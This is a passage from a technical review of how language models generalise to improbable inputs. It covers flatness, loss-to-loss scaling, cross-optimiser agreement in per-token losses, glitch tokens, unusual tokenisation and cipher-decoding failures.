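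A model whose loss is below the weighted average of the two original models' losses isn't necessarily better than both. If the original losses were 6.0 and 5.0, a model halfway between them with a loss of 5.4 would be better than the average of 5.5 but worse than the second model. The bend in the path also receives extra training, and mixing models may help even if they share an optimiser. To attribute the lower loss to the difference between AdamW and Muon, one would have to compare these results with paths between two AdamW models or two Muon models on the same unfamiliar text.

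### Evidence against flatness as a predictor

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) casts doubt on flatness as a practical guide. The study scored 224 fine-tuned versions of two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, on four business tasks. It varied the learning rate and batch size, and estimated flatness from the size of the gradients on sampled tokens.

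Within each combination of model, task and fine-tuning method, models with lower validation loss generally performed better. The rank correlations between loss and performance, pooled over tasks, ranged from −0.38 to −0.88. Flatness correlated more weakly with performance in every group, and in one group the sharper models did better. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that flatness does not reliably rank runs with matched loss.

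Their results also suggest that model size can make flatness look like a better predictor of quality than it is. Across nine models before fine-tuning, flatness had a correlation of −0.90 with quality, but this fell to about −0.15 after they removed the effect of size. This is a reason for caution about the earlier finding that larger models were both flatter and better at equal loss. Liu and colleagues made their measurements comparable by treating small models as parts of a large one, but size still varied along with flatness.

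O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their negative result doesn't refute Liu and colleagues. They varied the learning rate and batch size during fine-tuning, whereas Liu and colleagues compared pretrained models of equal loss. Their main test also used the same tasks as the fine-tuning. Among pairs of runs with losses within 0.01 nats, the flatter run did better in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group.

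Flatness was more closely related to abilities that fine-tuning hadn't targeted. Across eight models fine-tuned with AdamW or Muon, it correlated more strongly than loss with how well the models still followed general instructions (−0.71 compared with −0.36). On all four tasks, the Muon model was flatter and followed instructions better than the AdamW model. But the sample is small, and the choice of optimiser could have affected both flatness and instruction-following without one causing the other.

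### From benchmark questions to random strings

A new GSM8K problem is written in normal English and needs arithmetic that appears throughout the training text. If a model handled such problems badly, the cause would probably also raise its loss on common text. If it handled a string of random tokens or the impossible prompt abaa badly, the cause need not raise that loss.

The arguments for flatness and for closer minima don't easily extend to these sequences. Chen and colleagues' result applies to a new task that resembles the training sources, and a random string doesn't obviously resemble them. Even the bracket proof depends on someone supplying the right answers for random strings. There may be no right answer for abaa, so "better generalisation" doesn't determine whether the model should add two b's or stop.

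The gradient comparison behind Nexus does suggest a way to test these cases directly. Take a prompt and a possible completion, and let g be the gradient of the loss on that completion. A small SGD step on ordinary text lowers this loss by approximately

η × (g · g_train),

where η is the learning rate and g_train is the gradient on the ordinary text. One could calculate this for abaa followed by bb and for abaa followed by the end of the string, at many points in training on aⁿbⁿ. The results would show which completion ordinary strings were making more likely, even though neither sequence ever appears in the training data. For Adam or Muon, one would replace η × g_train with the step that the optimiser actually takes. Comparing the steps at the same weights would then separate the optimiser's immediate effect from differences that had built up earlier in training.

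## When training data matters more than architecture or optimiser

The largest comparisons of language models on natural text suggest that training data affects their predictions much more than architecture or optimiser does. These comparisons cover thousands of saved models, some with billions of parameters, so they are better evidence about ordinary text than experiments on toy languages. It is less clear whether their findings also apply to very improbable sequences.

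### From one loss to another

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They trained Mamba and Llama (a Transformer) on three collections of text: FineWeb-Edu (web pages chosen for educational content), C4 (a broader set of web pages) and a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. They also used models released by other groups. For each checkpoint they measured the loss on ordinary text and the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

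When they plotted one loss against the other, checkpoints from the same training setup fell on a single curve. This relationship is loss-to-loss scaling, and a shifted power law describes it well:

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

Here L_x and L_y are a model's losses on two datasets. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach on each dataset, and K and κ set the slope and bend of the curve. Suppose E_x is 2, E_y is 3, K is 1 and κ is 0.5. A model with a loss of 3 on the first dataset has a loss of 4 on the second. If its loss on the first falls to 2.25, its loss on the second falls to 3.5. More training or a larger model moves it along the curve but never brings its loss on the second dataset below 3.

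Changing the training data moved the whole curve, while replacing Llama with Mamba barely moved it. These are the results for models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens:

| Training data | Model | Loss on text from the same source | Average loss on five text collections | Average loss on benchmark answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.63 | 3.88 |
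| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 3.58 | 4.78 |

The models trained on the Pile had the lowest average loss on ordinary text but did much worse on benchmark answers than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. Changing the data shifted the average benchmark loss by up to 0.9, compared with at most 0.16 for changing the architecture.

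The two architectures' results did differ in places, though. The Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on text like their training data, but on a set of easy science questions Llama's loss was 5.73 and Mamba's was 5.27. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained slightly smaller models, which gives four Llama-Mamba pairs that had not trained on the Pile. In all four, Llama's loss on the Pile was 0.08 to 0.17 lower than Mamba's. The Pile contains a lot of code and scientific writing, so architecture may matter somewhat more on text less like the training data.

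Model size and context length had almost no effect on the curves, and the tokeniser had only a small one. The evidence on optimisers is much weaker. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried only Adam and AdamW, and excluded the Adam runs because most of them failed to converge. They could therefore compare only learning rates, schedules and strengths of weight decay, none of which changed the curve. They also cite earlier work in which adding layers gradually during training did change how loss relates to accuracy. The Nexus optimiser may be another exception, since it slightly lowered the loss on benchmark text at nearly the same pretraining loss.

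The shape of a Transformer seems to matter as little as the choice between Transformer and Mamba. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained 766 Transformers on FineWeb-Edu with randomly chosen depths, widths and numbers of attention heads. Models with the same loss had a similar range of scores on six multiple-choice tests, whatever their shape. This held even on the tests where scores did not rise steadily as the loss fell.

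Predicting the scores themselves is harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes of setting could alter the trend completely. The two findings are compatible because two architectures can share a curve even if nobody can write down a simple formula for it.

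### Frequency, phrases and similarity

Models of different architectures also learn in a similar order. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen examined 1,418 checkpoints, including some from Transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They also trained small Transformers, Mamba networks and RWKV networks (a modern recurrent design) on the same sequences in the same order, with six random seeds for each architecture.

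They then recorded the probability each checkpoint gave to more than 110,000 words in natural sentences that were absent from its training data, and tried to predict these probabilities from three simple quantities:

- the word's frequency in a training corpus
- its n-gram probability, which is how often it follows the preceding n − 1 words in that corpus, here with n = 5
- its similarity in meaning to the words before it

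Early in training, the models mostly predicted words according to how common they were. The three quantities together then explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, depending on the model. As training continued, word frequency became less influential and five-word sequences more so, until both levelled off. The share of variance the three quantities explained also fell, but after the first steps it never dropped below about half, even for the largest models. All three architectures went through the same phases.

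From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities of the three small architectures had pairwise correlations of at least 0.93. However, log-probabilities can be highly correlated even when the probabilities differ greatly. If one model gives three words log-probabilities of −2, −4 and −6, and another gives them −4, −8 and −12, the correlation is perfect, but the second model gives the last word about 400 times less probability. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) makes a similar point about two models that predict words by frequency alone but with different degrees of confidence.

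This study is good evidence that architecture has little effect on the course of learning, but it doesn't show that training data has a large effect. The phases were also the same for models trained on the Pile and on OpenWebText, another web collection. The fit changed little when the word counts came from the corpus a model had not trained on. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause of the phases.

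The models gave common words more probability than the five-word sequences alone would justify. They may also rely on word frequency in unfamiliar contexts, where they have no long matching sequences to use. But every test word came from a natural English sentence, so the study did not test this.

### Relative Generalization Invariance

The most direct comparison of optimisers is by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*. They asked whether two models find the same tokens hard, even if one model is better overall. For two models θ and θ′ and any two tokens d and d′, each with its own context, exact invariance means that

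L(θ, d) − L(θ, d′) = L(θ′, d) − L(θ′, d′),

where L is the loss on that token. Rearranging the equation shows that the gap between the two models must be the same for every token. For example, if one model has losses of 3.0 and 4.2 on two tokens and the other has 2.9 and 4.1, the second model is better by 0.1 on both, and the invariance holds.

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-style models on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, with six optimisers. Adam, Adam-mini and Lion adjust each weight separately, while Muon, Soap and Scion use the structure of whole weight matrices. The researchers used all six to train models with 124 million parameters, and used Adam and Muon to train models with 0.7 billion and 4.5 billion.

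They divided about 21 million tokens of new FineWeb text into 20,480 batches of 1,024 tokens and calculated each model's average loss on each batch. To measure agreement between models A and B, they used the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). After they subtracted each model's overall average, it was

CCC = 2 Cov(A, B) / (Var(A) + Var(B)),

where the covariance and variances are across batches. It equals 1 only if the gap between the models is the same on every batch. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one model's losses vary more than the other's.

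After about 2,000 training steps, the CCC between Adam and every other optimiser was above 0.95, even in the worst of ten random seeds. At 10,000 steps, Muon's loss was about 0.07 lower than Adam's on both easy and hard batches. The two larger sizes gave similar results. Changing the learning rate, momentum, warm-up or weight decay could delay the agreement but didn't prevent it.

The agreement also persisted with different initial weights and moderate changes in architecture. Zhang and colleagues replaced rotary position encoding with another method or with none, limited attention to nearby tokens, and changed the feed-forward layers. A network of width 384 agreed with one of width 768, but a network of width 64 did not. All these networks were Transformers, so the study doesn't show whether Mamba or an LSTM would agree with them.

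Changing the training data had a much larger effect. When one model trained on FineWeb and the other on scientific papers or computer code, the CCC stayed below 0.95 throughout training, even when both used Adam. When the other model trained on C4, which resembles FineWeb, the CCC rose fairly high partway through training and then fell again.

Because of this invariance, plots of training loss tend to have bumps in the same places for every optimiser. The difference in loss between successive batches is about 50 times as large as the change from a single update, so the bumps mostly show which batches were hard, and the same batches are hard for all the models.

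### Why the models might agree

Zhang and colleagues tested two general theories of wide networks. After 5,000 training steps, both the weights and the internal representations had moved far from where they started. This conflicts with the neural tangent kernel theory, in which the weights of a very wide network barely move and a fixed function, the kernel, determines how training on one example changes the prediction on another. The models trained with different optimisers had also moved away from one another, so the agreement in their losses didn't come from shared representations.

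Mean-field theory allows for large changes in the weights, but it describes the units of a very wide network as a population rather than individually. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the width from 768 to 192, the loss depended on the learning rate in a visibly different way, which they take as a sign that the mean-field description no longer applied. The results still agreed across optimisers. The sign is indirect, but this agreement makes it unlikely that the invariance depends on extreme width.

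Zhang and colleagues reject the simpler explanation that some text, such as a list of unfamiliar surnames, is hard for any good model, while other text, such as a legal notice that appears on thousands of websites, is easy. When they trained a model directly on a single validation example, its loss on that example fell to about 0.001, compared with roughly 3.4 to 3.6 after normal training. They conclude that the fixed difficulty of the text accounts for at most about 0.4% of the loss.

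That test can't rule out shared difficulty, because a model can memorise text that it could not have predicted. For example, a model that doesn't know the result of a fair coin toss has a loss of at least 0.69 nats on average when predicting it, but a model trained on one sentence reporting the result can memorise that sentence and reach almost zero. Shared difficulty would also explain why training data matters so much, because the text that is hard to predict differs between a model trained on code and one trained on web pages.

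Zhang and colleagues also prove that the invariance holds exactly in a small linear network trained with gradient descent, sign descent or a simplified Muon. The proof assumes that all the patterns to be learned are equally strong. Under its assumptions, the network's output is always the correct answer multiplied by a single number, so all inputs of the same length have the same loss, and both sides of the equation that defines the invariance are zero. Making the patterns equally strong also removes the differences in strength, which are where these optimisers diverge most in other toy problems. The proof therefore shows that exact invariance is possible but doesn't explain why it would appear in real text, where some patterns are far stronger than others.

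### The test on random tokens

In the experiment most relevant to very low-probability sequences, Zhang and colleagues evaluated models trained on FineWeb on other kinds of text. They compared a full-attention Transformer trained with Adam to Transformers that attended only to nearby tokens, trained with each of the optimisers. The CCC stayed high on C4. It was lower on scientific papers and code but generally rose during training. On tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, the models showed no clear agreement.

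A low CCC may mean that architecture and optimiser start to matter once the training data stops providing guidance, but it can also occur because the batches hardly differ from one another. *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data* (Parker, Scott and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in medicine, where researchers use the same coefficient to compare measuring devices. If all the patients have nearly the same breathing rate, two devices can get a low CCC even though their readings are reasonably close.

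Batches of random tokens are likely to be very similar in difficulty. Suppose the loss on a single random token has a standard deviation of 3 nats, mainly because some tokens are more common than others. If the tokens' losses are roughly independent, the average over 1,024 tokens has a standard deviation of only 3/√1,024, or about 0.09 nats. Batches of web text probably vary much more, because one may come from a recipe and another from a table of sports results. Their standard deviation might be 0.5 nats, for example.

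Now suppose that each model's average loss on a batch also varies by 0.1 nats for reasons specific to that model. With equal variances, the CCC is the shared variance divided by the total:

web text: 0.5² / (0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.96

random tokens: 0.09² / (0.09² + 0.1²) = 0.45

The models disagree by the same amount in both cases, but the first result passes the 0.95 threshold and the second falls far below it.

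This doesn't happen if the models disagree independently on each token. Averaging then reduces the disagreement and the shared variation equally, so the CCC on batches is about the same as on single tokens. A low CCC would then mean that the models really differ about which random tokens are likely. Batch averages alone can't distinguish these two cases. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement on single tokens, but on ordinary text.

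Their other measure of agreement doesn't help either. It compares the differences between batches under the two models, but divides by the size of those differences. When both models' losses have the same variance, it equals 2 × (1 − CCC), so it contains the same information as the CCC.

A measure in nats would be easier to interpret. Parker and colleagues describe the limits of agreement, which are the average gap between two devices, plus or minus about two standard deviations of that gap. For language models, these limits would show whether the gap varies more on random tokens than on web text. The lower agreement on papers and code is harder to attribute to uniform batches, since real documents vary a good deal, so it is better evidence that models start to differ as text becomes less like the training data.

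### How models can agree on text and differ in what they write

Even if two models' losses on random tokens agreed perfectly, we would learn little about what the models generate. Suppose that after a random prompt, one model gives 60% of its probability to repeating the last token and the other gives 60% to starting a new line. Each spreads its remaining 40% evenly over the rest of a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If the next token in the test is also random, both models almost always have a loss of about 11.7 nats. Their losses would agree almost perfectly even though their most likely outputs differ.

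The test measures the probability a model gives to one randomly chosen token, but a completion depends on the tokens the model gives the most probability. To compare completions, one would calculate the KL divergence between two models' full predictions after the same random prompts. The divergence between copies of the same model trained with two different seeds would be a baseline for judging how much changing the optimiser or architecture adds.

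A similar gap exists on ordinary text. Muon's advantage of 0.07 nats means that it typically gave the token that came next about 7% more probability than Adam did. Because probabilities must add up to 1, it must also have given less to some tokens that didn't come next, but the losses don't show which ones.

Two models with high overall agreement can also differ considerably on individual tokens. If single-token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats and the models have a CCC of 0.95, the difference between their losses on the same token can have a standard deviation of 0.95 nats, which is a factor of about 2.6 in probability.

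Fehlauer and colleagues found large differences of this kind between models with the same architecture, optimiser and training corpus. They compared five seeds of Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the Pile, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At many points in training, they calculated the KL divergence between the seeds' predictions on 4,662 tokens of ordinary text. The seeds became more alike while they were learning word frequencies, diverged sharply when they began to use context, and then slowly converged again. The loss fell throughout, so the models kept improving even while they diverged.

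Models trained from different seeds ended up with similar predictions where the next token was common, but where it was rare, their predictions differed more at the end of training than at the start. This is partly because untrained models all give every token nearly the same probability, so their predictions differ very little at first. Still, the result shows that an average over all tokens can hide persistent differences on rare ones. The larger models converged faster late in training, so the differences may be smaller in models of current size.

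Instability during training can add to these differences. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares nine seeds of the 410-million-parameter model. The two seeds whose loss had jumped suddenly during training ended up much further from the others. They were also outliers in performance, so they don't show that models with equal loss can behave differently.

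All these measurements use text that a model might realistically be given. If a type of prompt accounts for one in a billion positions, a test set of 21 million tokens has only about a 2% chance of containing one, so such prompts affect the curves and coefficients above as little as they affect the training loss. Agreement on web text is therefore compatible with the large differences between Transformers and LSTMs after impossible prompts in toy languages.

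Training data can also affect how a model responds to impossible prompts. In the adversarial and oracle versions of the aⁿbⁿ experiment, extra training examples largely determined whether the same Transformer kept the numbers of a's and b's equal. However, adding those examples meant that the prompts now appeared in training.

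## Untrained tokens, unusual tokenisation and improbable answers in large models

Large models sometimes receive input that is as unlike their training text as abaa is unlike the strings aⁿbⁿ. A prompt may contain a token that almost never appeared in training, or a familiar sentence split into unfamiliar tokens. The correct answer to a task may also be very improbable as text. A common explanation of the results is that models can handle an unseen sequence made of well-trained parts, but fail when one of the parts received almost no training.

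### How a token stays untrained

Glitch tokens are vocabulary entries that make a model behave strangely, usually because they were nearly absent from its training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) traces them to a mismatch between the text used to build the tokeniser and the text used to train the model. The title refers to " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that later models inherited.

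Byte-pair encoding builds tokens by merging frequent pairs, so one file that repeats an unusual string many times can create a token. In StarCoder2, a family of code models, several long tokens came from a single document that repeated a very long Java variable name. Merging also leaves intermediate fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome" as a step towards " TheNitromeFan", and the tokeniser never produces the shorter token where the longer one applies.

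The mismatch between tokeniser and training text is worst when developers reuse someone else's tokeniser. GPT-NeoX and its tokeniser were both trained on the Pile, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 severely under-trained tokens in the model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7, which used the same tokeniser with different training text.

Most models have two vectors for each token, an input vector and an output vector. The model scores each possible next token by comparing its output vector with the model's last activations, h.

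If a token never occurs in the training data, its input vector receives no gradient, so only weight decay can change it. Weight decay multiplies the vector by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the vector shrinks to about 5% of its original length after 100,000 steps and to about 0.01% after 300,000. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random starting value.

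The output vector does get gradients, because every prediction gives some probability to every token. When a token with probability p is not the correct next token, the gradient for its output vector is p × h, and gradient descent changes the vector by

−η × p × h.

When a token is not the correct answer, training pushes its output vector in a direction that lowers the token's score in similar contexts. An untrained token is never the correct answer, so it is only ever pushed this way. All untrained tokens get nearly the same pushes, so their output vectors end up pointing in similar directions. The model then has trouble both recognising such a token in its input and producing it as output, because a nearly zero input vector carries almost no information about which token it represents, and the output vector makes the token very unlikely to be chosen.

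Architecture and optimiser settings determine the final values of an untrained token's input and output vectors. Some models, including GPT-2 and Gemma, use a single vector for both input and output, so training updates that change how the model predicts the token also change how it reads the token. OLMo v1 had no weight decay on these vectors, while OLMo v1.7 did. GPT-NeoX applied weight decay only to weights in use at that step, so its unused input vectors did not shrink to zero. Land and Bartolo suggest that how weight decay is applied affects how much harm under-trained tokens do, but they know of no systematic test of this in recent models.

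### Finding them, and what they cause

Land and Bartolo look for these traces in the weights. If a model's input and output vectors are separate, they rank tokens by the length of the input vectors. If the model uses the same vectors for both, they rank tokens by how closely their vectors point in the average direction of tokens known to be unused. They take the most suspicious 2% and give the model repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% for every prompt.

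OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could compare the measures with actual token counts. The measures tracked those counts across ten orders of magnitude. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those were on the 2% shortlist. Across many models, severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

OpenAI's models before GPT-4o handled many of these tokens badly. Some models replaced the token with something else and then could not distinguish the input from the incorrect output, and some fell into repetition. Jamba, which combines Transformer and Mamba layers, had only six confirmed tokens of this kind, and often gave its output tokens probabilities unusually close to one. Land and Bartolo suggest that the architecture may be responsible, but one model isn't enough to separate the effect of the architecture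 from that of the training data.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used a broader definition. They asked seven models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. When they asked GPT-3.5 to repeat " davidjl", it answered "justice". When asked about "TheNitrome", an older OpenAI model wrote about curry dishes.

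The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 use the same tokeniser but shared only 33.56% of their glitch tokens (1,070 tokens). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which also use the same tokeniser, shared 65%. Li and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters influences which tokens fail, even when models train on the same data.

This is weaker evidence about untrained tokens than it seems. Land and Bartolo's stricter test confirmed only 20 tokens in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 32 in the 70-billion-parameter version, so most of the thousands in the broader count probably had some training. Tokens of the broader kind also made up more than 2% of the tokens in three widely used collections of instructions and conversations. Some of them must therefore be common, and a model may fail on those simply because it is bad at spelling or counting.

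### Detection and repair in 2026

Later detection methods rely less on known patterns in the vectors. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches for tokens that make a model's predictions uncertain when it is asked to repeat them. Starting from one token, it uses gradients to estimate this uncertainty for the 32 nearest neighbours, tests the eight with the highest estimates, and continues from the most uncertain of those. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it under three different prompts. Across ten models, an average of 612 of the first 1,000 candidates were glitch tokens, about 10% more than the best earlier method found.

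Recent models still have this problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Tang and colleagues ran the repetition, spelling and counting tests on every token in the vocabularies of ten open models, and between 11.9% and 19.5% of tokens failed at least one. These figures also use the broad definition, and between 15% and 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting test.

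Tang and colleagues repair glitch tokens without changing the model. They replace each glitch token in the input with other tokens that spell the same text. They search for a good replacement in advance and store it in a table. On average, this fixed 85% of glitch tokens, compared with 58% for an earlier method that edited the tokens' vectors and 71% for one that added a small trained component to the model.

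A model can pass the three tests and still handle the text poorly in use. The repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% on questions about named things, exact copying and code completion, all with glitch tokens in the input. About a third of the answers were still wrong, though the models would presumably have got some of those wrong even without glitch tokens.

### Familiar text in unfamiliar tokens

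The repair depends on models being able to read text split in ways their tokeniser never produces. Zheng and colleagues tested this ability on 20 benchmarks with three instruction-tuned models, which had been trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. They split the prompts either into single characters or at random, at least as finely as the tokeniser would. The table shows the share of normal performance each model kept.

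| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These results are impressive because the models had never trained on such sequences. An unfamiliar split sometimes even improved accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues divided ten-digit numbers into groups of three from the right instead of the left, Llama's accuracy at addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Grouping from the right makes each group cover the same powers of ten in both numbers. Splitting the input into single characters raised Llama's accuracy at describing code from 68.6% to 82.9%.

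Base models, which have had only next-token training, did much worse. Given a question split into single characters, they produced garbled text. One answer to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common in English.

The base models could still recognise the words. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly repeated 90.8% of words split into unusual tokens, almost as many as the instruction-tuned version (92.0%). Zheng and colleagues then showed each model a misspelt word in normal tokens and a correctly spelt word in unusual ones, and asked which was misspelt. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%, both close to chance.

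This suggests that both models treat unusual splits as misspellings. A document that begins with many misspellings will probably continue with more, so garbled text is a reasonable prediction if the prompt is evidence about its source. But the base model wrote "tio hear tio hear tio hear", which few human authors would write, so its prediction still seems poor.

Instruction tuning changed this behaviour without any examples of unusual splits. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model on instructions and responses, and 79% of the words it then wrote were common English words. The figure was 7% when they removed the markers between instruction and response, and 18% when they kept the markers but trained on ordinary passages cut in two. The model apparently needed to learn that a response is a separate piece of writing that need not share the prompt's style.

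### Correct answers that are improbable text

A model can also read its prompt without difficulty but fail because the right answer is an unlikely piece of text. The best-known evidence comes from *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models of the time on tasks with fixed answers, such as sorting words, reversing lists and decoding simple ciphers.

In a shift cipher, each letter moves a fixed number of places through the alphabet. The rule is the same for every message, so "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" should be as easy to recover as an ordinary question. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one.

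McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

For a cipher, P(input | output) should be zero for every output except the correct one, so P(output) should make no difference. But a network's estimates are never that exact. Suppose its estimate of P(input | output) is 20 times as high for the correct word as for a more ordinary one, but the rest of the sentence makes the ordinary word 100 times as probable. The network will then favour the ordinary word by 5 to 1. GPT-4 made this kind of error when it decoded a sentence about names being "chanted" for security reasons as one about names being "changed". On test sentences with one such unexpected word, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more ordinary sentence more often than the correct one.

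The probability of the input mattered less and had little or no effect on most tasks, which agrees with the good results on unusual splits. The exception was recalling the birthdays of public figures, where a model can't work out the answer and must have learned it from text about that person.

Accuracy depended heavily on how often a task appears in training. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on each of the shifts that are most common on the web (1, 3 and 13), but less than 3% on every other shift.

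These figures are dated because they come from models that had to answer at once. In the follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of steps before it answers. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also used more tokens to reach improbable answers.

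The rarity of a task affected o1 less than it had affected earlier models. When the answers were probable, o1 decoded ciphers with a shift of 12 about as well as those with the more common shift of 13. When the answers were less probable, it still did better with a shift of 13. Similarly, it sorted ordinary lists into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order equally well, but did substantially better at alphabetical order when every word began with the same letter.

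Step-by-step work can help because it lets a model decode a few letters at a time, though small errors still add up. The sentence about the jungle has 35 letters. A model that decodes each letter correctly 98% of the time, independently, would get the whole sentence right only 49% of the time. At 99.9% per letter, it would succeed 97% of the time. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the remaining effect could arise as the model writes each step, or when it favours a chain of steps that leads to a more plausible answer.

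The o1 preview is two years old and current models are far stronger, so its scores don't show how well they would do. A model that can write and run a short program can decode any shift cipher exactly, whatever the message contains. *CipherBank* (2025) still found the same kind of error in a wider set of ciphers. When the encrypted text had recognisable patterns, models tended to turn decoded fragments into plausible language instead of following the cipher's rule.

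### Testing the trained-parts explanation

Glitch tokens and unusual splits appear at first to fit the explanation well. The token for "fortawesome" has a poorly trained vector, and when a question about an icon library included it, a model described a game about building forts. By contrast, a prompt split into single characters contains only tokens that are common in training. *GlitchPatch* provides a more direct test by replacing a failing token with ones that work normally, while keeping the text and the model the same. The repair succeeded in 85% of cases, which suggests that the token itself caused most of the failures.

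But replacing a glitch token with well-trained parts often failed to fix it. When Tang and colleagues used single characters or bytes, with no limit on length, they fixed only 48% to 54% of glitch tokens in three models. Splitting each token into the two pieces the tokeniser had built it from fixed 38% to 44%. The higher rate came from testing several replacements for each token and keeping the best.

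How the parts combine also mattered. To choose which replacements to test on Qwen3.8-27B, Tang and colleagues estimated how often each part and each pair of neighbouring parts caused errors. When they ignored the pairs, the share of repaired tokens fell by almost 6 percentage points, although every part had passed all three tests by itself. The same model handled "Infrastructure" correctly as one token but not as three.

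*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* tested 27 languages and found that random splits lowered performance by 24% on average for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already breaks into many pieces. They largely persisted when the unusual split had almost the same number of tokens as the normal one, so longer input doesn't explain them. The models may have done worse because they were trained less often on those particular pieces, but the study didn't measure how often each piece occurred.

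Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on up to 30 differently split versions of each English training question raised its accuracy on randomly split questions from 71.8% to 74.8%. Accuracy on normally split questions rose by about as much, so the relative drop in accuracy from random splitting stayed near 8.6%.

Base models are a harder case for the explanation, because they recognise unusually split words and still write nonsense after them. Shift ciphers are harder still, because every letter is a well-trained part, yet GPT-4's accuracy depended on the size of the shift and the probability of the answer. If the rule for moving letters by 12 places counts as an untrained part, that might explain the effect of the shift, but not why the same rule works better on some messages than on others. Counting rules as parts also makes the explanation hard to test, since almost any failure could then be put down to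 an untrained part. To make a prediction, one has to decide what the parts are, and measure how well the model has learned them, before looking at the result.

*Rashid* (2026) describes a task that is hard even though the symbols are familiar. Models received text in which each letter had been secretly replaced with another, and had to recover the original without knowing its language. Their attempts bore no relation to the source text, even when they were explicitly told to decipher it. The result doesn't isolate any weakness in how models combine parts, because this task is much harder than a shift cipher. The number of possible substitutions is enormous, and the standard method needs a lot of text.

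The explanation is also of little help with abaa. Both letters are as well trained as any token can be, and so are the pairs ab and aa. The remaining pair, ba, never occurs in training, which gives some reason to expect unusual behaviour after it but doesn't predict the completion.
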